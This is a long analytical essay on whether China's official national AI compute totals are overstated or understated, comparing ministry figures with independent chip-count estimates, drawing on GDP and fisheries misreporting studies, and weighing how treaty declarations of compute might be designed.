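Public money encourages this. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent for data centres, and vouchers that help AI companies pay for compute. President Xi Jinping has rebuked local leaders for all choosing the same few industries, including computing power. But Guizhou, a poor south-western province, is still building despite its high debts, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) found towns and counties beating some major cities to new investments.

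Subsidies can also reward false claims about how chips are used or who made them. If a city pays part of each rental, a data centre and a colluding customer could both gain by reporting chip-hours that nobody used. Since November 2025, some data centres with Chinese-made chips have been able to get up to half off their electricity bills. A site that draws 10 megawatts all year at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour pays about 35 million yuan, so an operator who passed off Nvidia chips as Huawei's could save up to 17.5 million yuan. This would inflate the country's count of domestic chips without changing its total.

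#### How many chips are idle?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate that customers used 32% of the chip-hours that AI computing centres supplied in the first half of 2024. Huxiu gives 36.8% for 2025, or 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion chip-hours. Usage at some sites is much lower. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* cites a state newspaper's report on a centre outside a western city. Less than half of its racks had servers, and those servers were in use less than 30% of the time, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use.

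These percentages must cover only some of China's chips. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, but ChinaTalk reports a cautious estimate that China added 1 million chips in 2024 alone. The figures probably leave out most of the chips that large technology companies run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive has said that hardly any of the chips in its cloud servers are idle.

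Chips can be idle in one place while companies elsewhere are short of them. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," a Shanghai network executive told a conference in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Many local centres are far from customers and skilled staff, and some opened to serve companies that have since stopped training their own large models. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, says that moving a model between different makers' chips can also require engineers to rewrite a lot of code.

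#### What 71.4% might mean

The industry ministry's figure is much higher. In July 2026 it put the overall utilisation rate of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), which doesn't explain how the ministry measured it. "Computing facilities" may include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.

The Chinese industry uses at least five measures of utilisation, according to Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026). An operator can report how many racks contain equipment, how much of the equipment stays switched on, how hard the chips work, how much training time remains after delays and breakdowns, or how much of the compute earns money. If the ministry counted racks containing equipment, its 71.4% figure could be as accurate as the 36.8% figure for chip-hours.

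Local officials also have a reason to report high utilisation. According to The Strategist, Beijing wants every data centre to reach at least 60% and doesn't want large new ones in cities where existing centres are below 50%. A city that reports 45% could therefore lose the chance to build another large centre. China Electronics News (2026) reports that the ministry is setting up automated monitoring of computing capacity across the country. This could make overreporting harder if the readings come directly from the machines, though officials or operators would still have to connect the machines honestly.

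### When unused capacity makes a total false

If the rule is to count installed chips, a declaration can be accurate even when many of the chips are idle. A rival would be foolish to ignore an idle H100, since its owner could put it to work within hours. Low utilisation shows that a city wasted money, but the city may still have reported its purchases accurately.

Counting planned capacity as existing capacity can inflate a declared total. Huxiu reports that data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had about 12.5 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity in June 2026, and calls this a more than tenfold expansion from the 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. Only the 2026 figure includes planned sites, so the comparison shows little about how much the city had built. A provincial official who listed the 12.5 gigawatts as existing capacity could overstate the total by several gigawatts.

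The ministry's wording leaves some room for overcounting. According to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), a vice-minister counted the racks of computing centres "in use" in 2025, then gave the country's AI compute in EFLOPS without repeating that phrase. He may have meant it to cover both numbers. If he didn't, the total could include chips in finished halls that hadn't opened. The total could also count some chips twice, for instance if a telecom company builds a centre for a city and both report it.

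Unusable capacity is harder to classify. According to ChinaTalk, An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, told Chinese journalists that some "10,000-GPU clusters" are fake because the owner's chips are spread over several sites and can't work together. Others are in one building, but the operator splits them up and never trains a single model on all of them. The chips are real in both cases, so a count of them would be correct, but a foreign analyst who assumed that every such cluster could train a leading model would overestimate what the country could do.

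None of these reports describes officials declaring chips that don't exist. The incentives to inflate are clear, but the evidence that they have distorted China's compute total is circumstantial. Economic growth and fish catches are better tests of whether such incentives distort official figures, because researchers have compared the figures for both with independent evidence.

### Growth seen from space

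A growing economy usually gives off more light at night, and satellites can measure that light without relying on government figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses this to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. The paper uses data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and separates democracies from autocracies by their Freedom House ratings, according to a summary of the same name by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

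Martinez compared how much reported GDP rose in democracies and autocracies for a given increase in light. For example, a 10% increase in light might typically come with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4% more in autocracies. Either autocracies produce more for the same increase in light, or they inflate their figures. He found a gap of this kind and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After twenty years at that rate, official figures would overstate the size of the economy by about 15%.

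Martinez still found the gap after checking many other ways the two groups of countries might differ, though he couldn't rule out every one. An autocracy that builds steelworks or pumps oil, for example, might grow without becoming much brighter. The satellites of the time also couldn't distinguish a bright city centre from an even brighter one, so they missed some growth in large cities.

The timing is more persuasive. In an earlier draft, Martinez found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Changes in how much lighting an economy needs would not easily explain the election result. The aid result also fits evidence from Kerner and colleagues that some governments under-report their income to stay eligible, since a government has less reason to do so once it has lost eligibility.

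The estimate is an average, so it can't show how much any one country exaggerates. It also can't show whether leaders ordered the false figures or received them from subordinates. Soviet authorities executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because they disliked its results, and a statistician who remembers something like that may falsify figures without being told to.

### Fish on paper

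China's fisheries case shows more clearly how lower-level officials can inflate a total. China reported catching more than 15 million tons of fish a year in the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of the world's total, according to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles these figures, lacked the capacity to audit them.

Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly, of the University of British Columbia, divided the oceans into 176,000 cells. They worked out how the catch in each depended on conditions such as depth, surface temperature and plant growth, and used this to predict the catch everywhere. The predictions were reasonable for most of the world but far below what China reported. They estimated that the 1999 catch in China's own waters was barely half the official figure. With their numbers in place of China's, the world's catch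 had been falling since 1988, while the official statistics had made it look stable.

According to Watson and colleagues' background study, superiors promoted local officials for raising production, and the people who collected the statistics worked in the same fisheries bureaucracy. From 1985 to 1999, villages in Daishan, a coastal county, competed for the title of "Ten Thousand Tonnes Village", and their townships competed to have the most winners. In 1997, inspectors found 60,000 violations of China's statistics law across all subjects, more than half of which involved false reports or tampering.

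A prediction based on depth and temperature might miss the effects of heavy fishing, which removes large predators and can leave more small fish to catch. Watson and colleagues considered this shift and concluded that it couldn't explain such large catches. They also cite more direct evidence from two Chinese fisheries officials, who looked at a group of monitored trawlers in the South China Sea. The trawlers' catch per kilowatt of engine power fell by more than half between 1986 and 1998, while official statistics for the region implied that it had risen. The officials estimated over-reporting there at 30 to 40%. That is lower than Watson and Pauly's estimate for the whole country, but it doesn't depend on their model.

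The Chinese government responded in 1998 by announcing that catches would no longer grow. Reported catches then stayed flat. This was no more believable than the earlier growth, but local officials could no longer win promotion by reporting more fish. China later lowered its domestic figures by 13%, a much smaller correction than Watson and Pauly's work implied.

### The same state, erring the other way

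Twelve years later Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues accused China of underreporting its catch instead. *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century* estimated that Chinese vessels working far from home caught 4.6 million tonnes a year between 2000 and 2011. China had reported an average of 368,000 tonnes to the FAO, about a twelfth as much.

The researchers who estimated China's catch in foreign waters had no official records, because the contracts between Chinese companies and African governments were secret. Instead, they collected more than 500 reports of Chinese vessels in the waters of 93 countries and their territories. Groups of at least ten researchers independently estimated how many vessels were working in each place, and the team multiplied the average by a typical catch for each type of vessel. Repeating the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs gave a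 range of 3.4 to 6.1 million tonnes.

Richard Grainger, the FAO's head of fisheries statistics, called the estimate "far, far too high" in Scientific American's *China Estimated to Dramatically Underreport Its Overseas Fishing Catch*. An earlier study had put the unreported catch of all countries in West Africa at 300,000 to 560,000 tonnes, while Pauly's team attributed 2.9 million tonnes there to China alone. The total also looks high for the size of the fleet. The team counted at least 900 vessels, which implies an average catch of up to 5,100 tonnes each, about four times what they assumed for a typical bottom trawler. Either a few very productive ships caught most of the fish, or the fleet had many more than 900 vessels.

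The counting rule may explain part of the gap. Pauly and colleagues counted any vessel with Chinese officers and crew as Chinese, whatever flag it flew, so they included ships whose catch another government might report as its own. Similarly, China and Malaysia might both count a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the error than on its direction. A Chinese fisheries official told the European Union in 2012 that China's overseas catch was 1.15 million tonnes a year, about three times what the country had been reporting to the FAO. Pauly thought this figure was right for the fish the fleet brought back to China but too low for its total catch.

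Pauly and colleagues attribute the inflated figure for the catch at home to officials who gain by appearing to fulfil the plan, and the low figure for the catch abroad to secrecy. Both errors also depend on the lack of an independent statistical service. The two-audience theory described earlier assumes one sender who weighs both audiences, but here different people may have produced the two errors without consulting each other.

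The same could happen with compute. Local officials want credit for the chips in their cities, but nobody gets promoted for reporting chips that a company rents abroad, and reporting them could endanger the rental. Suppose China had 1 million H100-equivalents at home but declared 1.2 million, and had 500,000 abroad but declared 100,000. The declared total would be 1.3 million instead of 1.5 million. An analyst who knew that local officials exaggerate by a fifth, and reduced the whole total to correct for this, would get 1.08 million, which is further from the truth than the declared total.

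## Which bias dominates for AI compute

China announces a national total for its AI compute several times a year, which is the closest any major AI power comes to declaring its compute. Chinese officials have reasons both to overstate the total and to understate it. Independent researchers have estimated China's compute by counting chips, and comparing their estimates with the official total gives a rough idea of whether it is too high or too low.

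### What the official totals count

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports "intelligent computing capacity", meaning the speed of GPUs and other AI chips but not ordinary processors. The last column of the table shows each total divided by 0.989, assuming the ministry adds up peak 16-bit speeds without sparsity.

| Date | Official total, in EFLOPS | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
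| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

The 16-bit part of the assumption is well supported. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, labelled the first total "FP16" (16-bit). A vice-minister announced the second in January, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and the National Data Administration later published the same number with the FP16 label, as Huanqiu reported. Xinhua (2026) also gives the label for the latest total. The March figure, from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), lies almost exactly halfway between the totals before and after it, so it is very probably 16-bit as well.

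The label doesn't show whether the totals include sparsity. If the ministry copied Nvidia's headline speeds, it would count every Nvidia chip at double its ordinary speed. If those chips provided half of China's real capacity, the totals would be 50% too high, and the real capacity behind the latest total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

The scope is even less clear. A national total presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but it may or may not include military sites.

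#### An eightfold rise on paper

Older Chinese totals are on a different scale from newer ones. The ministry put the country's AI compute at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of 280 EFLOPS for computing of all kinds, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Three months later, the ministry's figure for AI compute was 748 EFLOPS. It also put AI's share of all computing at 35%, which implies that ordinary computing had grown sevenfold in those three months, faster than anyone could have installed the servers.

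The ministry almost certainly changed the numerical precision it uses to measure compute. Earlier official statistics used 32-bit numbers. An H100 is about fifteen times faster at 16 bits than at 32, and the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, is about three times faster, so an eightfold rise is plausible for a mix of chips. The market research firm IDC had also estimated China's AI compute in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, close to the ministry's new figure.

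China's 2023 compute plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The 1,590 EFLOPS announced for 2025 is about fifteen times that AI target, but the two figures use different units and can't be compared directly. On the old scale, China had 90 EFLOPS of AI compute with a year to go, so it was roughly on schedule. The much larger totals announced later are therefore no evidence for or against CSIS's suggestion that the target was a feint.

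#### Two totals for the same day

Chinese officials sometimes give different compute totals for the same date. In August 2026 the head of the National Institute of Data Development said that China had 2,400 EFLOPS at the end of June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). This was 215 EFLOPS more than the ministry's total for that date, a difference of about 217,000 H100-equivalents. He also said it was 50.9% more than at the end of 2025, which implies a starting total of 1,590 EFLOPS, the same as the ministry's. The two bodies must therefore have counted the first half of 2026 differently.

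He added that eight regions the government has designated as computing hubs held nearly 90% of the total. Official data for early 2025, cited by CAICT, put the hubs' total compute at 215.5 EFLOPS. About 174 of that was for AI, less than a quarter of the national AI total at the time. Officials probably drew the hubs' boundaries more widely for the later figure, because under the same definitions AI compute outside the hubs would have fallen from about 570 EFLOPS to 240 during a building boom.

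### Why the total doubled in late 2025

The official total rose by only 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025, then by 802 EFLOPS over the next six months, equal to about 811,000 H100s. Growth slowed to about 300 EFLOPS a quarter in 2026. In February 2025, Gu reported in a Chinese news article that IDC had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for that year, but the official figure was 53% higher.

New chips alone probably can't explain such a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to press coverage quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. They therefore gained an average of about 115,000 a quarter, while the official total implies a gain of more than 400,000 a quarter in late 2025. Epoch AI's figures exclude smuggled chips, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that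 smugglers brought in only about 312,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2025.

The official growth looks much more reasonable over two years. Gu gives IDC's estimate for 2024 as 725.3 EFLOPS, up 74.1% from the year before, which implies about 417 EFLOPS for 2023. The rise from 417 to the official 1,590 is equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s. Over the same two years, Epoch AI's count rose by about 0.92 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling adds 0.45 million, for a total of 1.37 million. This comparison joins IDC's series to the official one, but the two were only 3% apart in early 2025.

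The chips the ministry added to its count in late 2025 could well exist, even if many arrived earlier. Nvidia sold H20s to China until April 2025, and buyers who expected a ban may have bought more than they could install at once. Officials may also survey data centres too rarely to notice new ones promptly.

A wider counting rule may also explain some of the rise. In August 2025 a vice-minister reported 10.85 million racks in "computing centres", according to Huanqiu. The end-of-year figure was 13.73 million racks in "computing facilities". The new phrase could cover more kinds of sites, or the agency that gave the second figure may just prefer it. Either way, the reported number of racks rose as much in six months as in the previous eighteen.

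An unannounced change from counting facilities to counting equipment could have an even larger effect. For 2023, CAICT published two totals for computing of all kinds: 230 EFLOPS based on data centres and 435 EFLOPS based on six years of equipment shipments. Switching from the first method to the second would nearly double the total without any new construction. But there is no sign that the ministry did this, and it wouldn't explain the extra racks.

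Deliberate inflation is harder to test. Some local figures certainly reflect carelessness. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) says the city added 38 EFLOPS in 2025 to reach 60, so it should have started the year with 22, but CAICT had already credited it with more than 33. CAICT states that its figure for Shenzhen, 62 EFLOPS, includes sites under construction. If a national official overlooked that qualification when adding up the cities, the total would include chips not yet installed.

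Most of the late-2025 jump was probably real capacity that the official count had been slow to include, and a wider definition probably added some of the rest. Local exaggeration may have contributed, but the estimated chip supply is large enough that it could explain the jump without exaggeration.

### The claim that China has 6,000 times more

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of compute. The article, which The Star ran under the title *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with the computing power of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS for those machines.

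The article concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The ministry's total is for 16-bit calculations and the Top500 figure is for 64-bit ones, and the Top500 list leaves out most of China's commercial data centres and many of its supercomputers.

The article's adjustment for precision reduces the ministry's total to roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS, equivalent to dividing it by between 8 and 16. That is about right for Nvidia's A100, whose 64-bit matrix circuits run at a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed, but the reduction is far too small for many of the chips China has. The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but only about 1 trillion at 64. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which would add 221 EFLOPS to the ministry's total but only 1.5 EFLOPS at 64 bits. The true 64-bit capacity of China's AI chips is therefore probably well below 120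 EFLOPS.

Even the adjusted range is 400 to 700 times the Top500 figure, mostly because the list covers so little. When LineShine joined the list in June 2026 with 2.198 EFLOPS, China's listed computing power rose about eightfold. The ratio of the ministry's latest total to the listed figure would have dropped from 7,000 to about 900, even though China's AI compute had hardly changed. The 6,000-fold gap is therefore not evidence that China inflated its national total or hid a reserve.

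### What independent researchers find

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published Aqib Zakaria's count, in H100-equivalents, of the chips that China had bought, smuggled and made, plus those its companies could use over the internet.

| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
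| Chips rented remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million in China, or 1.4 million without smuggled chips. Zakaria converted chips using their 8-bit speed rather than their 16-bit speed, but this makes little difference here because the A100, H20 and H100 are all about twice as fast at 8 bits, counting whole-number calculations for the A100.

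His count is best compared with the official total for the end of 2025, since much of his data stops then or earlier. That total was 1.61 million, about 11% below his estimate that includes smuggled chips and 18% above his estimate that excludes them. The ministry's total for March was 1.90 million, 5% above the higher estimate.

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's estimate of 1.16 million for the end of 2025 covers Chinese companies' chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled or rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei also add up to 1.16 million, but the two totals are not fully independent. Zakaria took much of his data from Epoch AI, so an error there would affect both.

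ChinaTalk's estimate for other Chinese chipmakers adds about 200,000 to Epoch AI's figure, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000. The sum is about 2 million, a quarter more than the official total for that date. With the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range, the sum is 1.65 million, almost the same as the official total. Neither comparison suggests that the ministry inflated its total, although it shouldn't count every chip that has ever reached China, because some have failed and others are still in boxes.

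#### A check from the demand side

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese users need, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He and Zakaria didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so the agreement is striking, but the way he reached his figure makes it less persuasive.

Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He divided this by 55% to allow for quiet hours and spare capacity, then added 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. He then divided that total by 20%, his guess at the share of all chips China has ever bought that are in use at any given moment. Using 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

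This seems to count some idle time twice. If 20% of all chips are working at any moment, the total is the number working divided by 20%. On his figures, training averages about 34,000 H100-equivalents over a year, so the number working is about 271,000. That implies a total of 1.4 million, half his result, which would have to cover the chips both in China and abroad.

Corvino also increased DeepSeek's disclosed training time by half, because he thinks Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to minimise the compute they disclose. He may be right, but his estimate assumes that they understate their compute, so it can't be evidence that they do.

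#### How much misreporting could the estimates hide?

Even if ChinaTalk's central estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips are exactly right, uncertainty about smuggling alone means that China could hold anywhere from 1.56 million to 2.71 million H100-equivalents. The official total for March could therefore be as much as 22% too high or 30% too low.

Even perfect agreement would have several possible explanations. The ministry might have counted every smuggled chip. It might have left them all out, while cities exaggerated their other chips by a similar amount. Or Huawei might have made more chips than anyone outside China realised. Telling these apart would require knowing which chips are in the official total, but its only published breakdowns are by place.

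### Countries that publish less

According to The Star, the United States publishes no national total because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards. Outsiders still know a lot about it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is around 14 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Google alone had about 5 million, more than twice China's latest official total.

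The United States has little need to declare how much AI compute it has, unlike the seller with the fullest box in Grossman's apple example, because company accounts and Nvidia's sales figures already show its lead.

A small percentage error in an American total would matter more than a large one in a Chinese total. If Washington understated a total of 14 million H100-equivalents by a tenth, it would hide 1.4 million, as many as ChinaTalk estimates China has without smuggled chips. Outside estimates would struggle to expose such a lie, because their own uncertainty can be as large. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips that Google designs for itself, for example, ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

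The four biggest American cloud companies also would not say, when ChinaTalk asked, what share of their compute served Chinese firms. They hold some of the best evidence on how much compute China rents, and rented compute is the largest category in ChinaTalk's count.

Customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, which is too much to ignore. China's 10% is much higher than the 5% it owns in Epoch AI's other count, partly because the two counts use different rules and cover different chips.

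A smaller country that buys American chips can't easily lie to Washington about how many it has, because the sellers know how many it bought. It has more freedom to exaggerate what it plans to build and to keep quiet about who rents its data centres. Malaysia recorded far fewer server exports to China than China recorded importing from Malaysia. This may be an example of understatement where sanctions are a risk, but exporters fill in the customs forms and smugglers have reason to falsify them, so the gap is weak evidence of what the Malaysian government wanted people to believe.

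### Is inflation the main problem in public totals?

Chinese officials use the total for prestige. When the head of the National Data Administration announced 780,000 PFLOPS in August 2025, he said it was the second-largest capacity in the world, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). His agency repeated the ranking the next year. But China would rank second on any of the independent estimates, so it doesn't need to exaggerate to claim that rank.

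The pressure to inflate may grow. The ministry wants the country to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), but at the recent pace of about 300 EFLOPS a quarter, it would reach only about 7,600. Meeting the target requires growth of about 40% a year, which would be easy if the past year's 177% growth continued but hard if chip shortages slowed it. County officials who fall behind in 2029 will have more reason than they do now to count unopened halls.

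Automated monitoring could help test whether the reported total is inflated. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If automated readings replace officials' reports, and those reports were inflated, the total should fall or stall even while companies keep buying chips. A total of about 2,800 EFLOPS at the end of 2026 would continue the present trend and be modest evidence against inflation, provided the published figure actually uses the monitoring data.

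Estimates of the compute at individual sites would be better evidence. TechNode reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each in mid-2026. The legal and Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count average about a third of an H100 each, so the 52 sites could together hold as little as about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the official total. Researchers would have to estimate how many accelerators each of the 52 sites has, and then sample smaller sites. If they repeatedly found half-empty halls where officials claimed full ones, inflation would become the best explanation for much of the total.

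### Where understatement is more likely

China's official compute total nearly tripled in a year while the United States was tightening its export controls. China would be unlikely to publish such a figure if fear of those controls determined it, and the figure is not obviously too low. This is fairly strong evidence against deliberate understatement of the total, though not against hiding particular chips within it.

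The best evidence of understatement comes from narrower disclosures with more direct consequences. Chinese institutions withdrew from the Top500 after sanctions, and DeepSeek acknowledged its A100s only when the admission carried little risk. Neither case involves a false national total, and DeepSeek may have had no banned chips to hide, but both suggest that Chinese organisations disclose less as the information becomes more useful to export-control officials.

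Two kinds of evidence could count against this explanation. The first is a leaked government register of chips that added up to the published total and included large numbers of banned Nvidia chips, which would show that the ministry had counted them despite the risk. The second may arrive sooner, because foreign data centres with too many Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get American licences. If Chinese companies still describe their overseas rentals in public documents after that, fear of losing the chips can't be affecting disclosure much. Understatement will look more likely if those descriptions disappear but the data centres stay busy.

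The official total also has no limit attached to it, so the ministry loses no chips by announcing a higher figure. The Soviet army, by contrast, had to destroy tanks that it declared. The Chinese series therefore can't show how Beijing would behave under a treaty that capped its compute. The history of arms treaties suggests that Beijing would then have a much stronger reason to understate its total.

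### What the totals leave out

So far, omissions and ambiguous units have misled readers more than any proven false number. Leaving out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad removes about 36% of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. The change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers multiplied the official total by eight. A journalist who compared the total with the wrong list got a ratio of 6,000. By contrast, comparisons with independent estimates are compatible with no error in the official total, and the range of smuggling estimates implies an error of at most 30%.

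Translation adds to the confusion. Xinhua reported in English that the ministry's "utilization rate" was 71.4%. The Chinese version uses a term for the share of racks that operators have filled. A glossary from Beijing's city government treats the two terms as synonyms, so the translation wasn't wrong, but a foreign reader would naturally think the chips were busy 71.4% of the time.

The declared total also overstates how much compute the government can direct. China's national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS of compute, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is only 7% of the 1,590 EFLOPS total at the end of 2025. A rival who assumed Beijing could put the whole total into a single project would greatly overestimate what the platform can do now.

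None of this has to be deliberate. The ministry may have moved to 16-bit numbers because AI engineers use them, and it has a practical reason to leave out foreign data centres because it doesn't regulate them. Officials in Washington will be misled either way. The missing breakdown by chip type looks more deliberate, because the ministry could probably compile one and it would help BIS more than anything else in the statistics.

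Silence is therefore the best answer for now, but only because understatement and inflation remain poorly tested as alternatives. That would change if inspectors found, say, a million more or fewer H100-equivalents in China than the ministry had announced. An error that large would matter as much as all the compute that China is thought to rent abroad. If Beijing listed its chips by type, location and user, and foreign analysts' estimates barely changed, that would show that the omissions had mattered less than they seem to.

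## Choosing what is declared and who sees it

China's industry ministry decides for itself what its compute total includes, when to publish it and how much detail to give. An agreement between states would have to settle all three, and each choice changes what a state gains or loses by declaring a larger number.

### Public or confidential

Investors, voters and local officials can see a published total, and they mostly reward a large number. If states exchange their totals in confidence, these groups no longer see them, and much of the reason to inflate disappears. Foreign governments still see the totals, and some of them run export controls or plan for war, so understatement becomes the main worry. Confidentiality also keeps independent researchers from checking the totals. They can compare China's official total with their own counts only because the ministry publishes it.

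How honestly a state declares its compute depends heavily on which offices can read its confidential declaration. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would collect the declarations and protect them from outsiders, but it would have to pass them all, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Unless Washington kept the declarations from BIS, the US agency that runs export controls, Chinese officials would have to assume that BIS was reading them.

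Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that a neutral institution might carry out the early checks, with the rival state seeing the inspectors' reports only after a delay. The delay could shrink as the two sides got used to the arrangement. This would weaken the motive to understate, but both governments would first have to find an institution they trusted with the data.

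#### One state, two numbers

Suppose a state holds 2 million H100-equivalents. It publishes a national total and also gives a treaty partner a confidential inventory by chip type. The earlier formula puts each declaration at x + (v − c)/k, where v and c are the benefit and cost of declaring another million and k is the penalty for errors. These values are invented:

| | v | c | k | Declaration (millions) |
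|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public total | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2.20 |
| Confidential inventory | 1 | 4 | 20 | 1.85 |

The public total is 200,000 too high because investors like a high figure and BIS can learn little from a total alone. The inventory is 150,000 too low because the chip types it lists help identify suppliers. Its k is higher than the public total's because the partner's intelligence agencies will examine the inventory line by line.

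The partner can see the gap of 350,000 but can't tell which number is wrong. The state will probably say that the two numbers measure different things, for instance that the public total includes chips awaiting installation.

If the agreement requires the inventory to add up to the published total, the state has to choose one number for both readers, so the incentives and the penalties add together. The net incentive is 2 − 3 = −1 and k is 30, which gives a declaration of 1.967 million. The error falls to 33,000.

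Giving both readers a single number works well here because the incentives to understate and to inflate nearly cancel. In general, the number lands somewhere between the two the state would have given them separately, so if both readers rewarded a large total, it would still be inflated. A correct total can also hide false entries, such as smuggled chips that the state has relabelled as domestic ones. A government that dislikes the rule may stop publishing.

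### Exact figures or bands

A state could declare a range, such as "between 2 and 3 million" H100-equivalents. This reveals less than an exact figure, so a government that would refuse to declare an exact figure might agree to it. Small lies within a band also become pointless, because a state that has 2.6 million and claims 2.5 million still declares the same range. Near a boundary, however, a small lie becomes much more valuable because it can put the state in a different band.

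Suppose a state gains 2 for every million by which it looks smaller, and k = 40. If it has to give an exact figure, it declares 50,000 too few. If it instead declares a band a million wide, and readers assume the middle of the band, it gains 2 by claiming the band below its own. Suppose the penalty depends on how far its true holding lies above the band it claims. A state that holds 2.2 million then faces a penalty of only 0.8 for claiming "1 to 2 million", so it lies. A state that holds 2.5 million would face a penalty of 5, so it tells the truth. States in the "2 to 3 million" band understate only if they hold less than about 2.32 million.

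If states' holdings were spread evenly, about a third of states would claim the wrong band, and each lie would shift readers' estimates by 1 million. Bands of 2 million would reduce that share to 22%, but readers would learn less from each declaration. The same arithmetic applies to states that want to look bigger, except that the ones that lie are just below a boundary.

States could declare their compute in bands, or ranges, instead of exact figures. Bands suit an early exchange with no limit attached, and they go out of date more slowly than exact figures. At China's recent pace of about 300 EFLOPS a quarter, a country would take about ten months to cross a band 1,000 EFLOPS wide. Bands suit a treaty limit badly, because a limit that falls inside a band does not show whether a state in that band has exceeded it. Making the limit a boundary between bands fixes this, but states are then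 most tempted to lie near the limit, where accurate declarations matter most.

### Totals, sites and chip types

If an agreement requires only a national total, an official can add 200,000 imaginary chips by changing one number. If it requires a list of sites, he has to give an address for the chips, and a foreign government can look at that address in a satellite photograph. Site lists therefore discourage inflation. They also make an omission easier to prove, because finding one large data centre missing from the list would be enough. Harack and colleagues point out that once a state has declared what it has, others only need to find a discrepancy.

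But the same addresses would help an attacker or BIS, so a state has more reason to leave sensitive sites out of its declaration. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret weapons and factories, so that they can admit inspectors without exposing anything else. They also want research on military data centres built in containers, which inspectors might check before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed locations.

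The draft by Scher and colleagues would go further and require serial numbers where they exist, along with details of how the chips are connected. Serial numbers would stop Malaysia and China from both counting the same rented chip. Matching them to Nvidia's records would also reveal each chip's first buyer, so they are the riskiest entry in the register for anyone with smuggled hardware.

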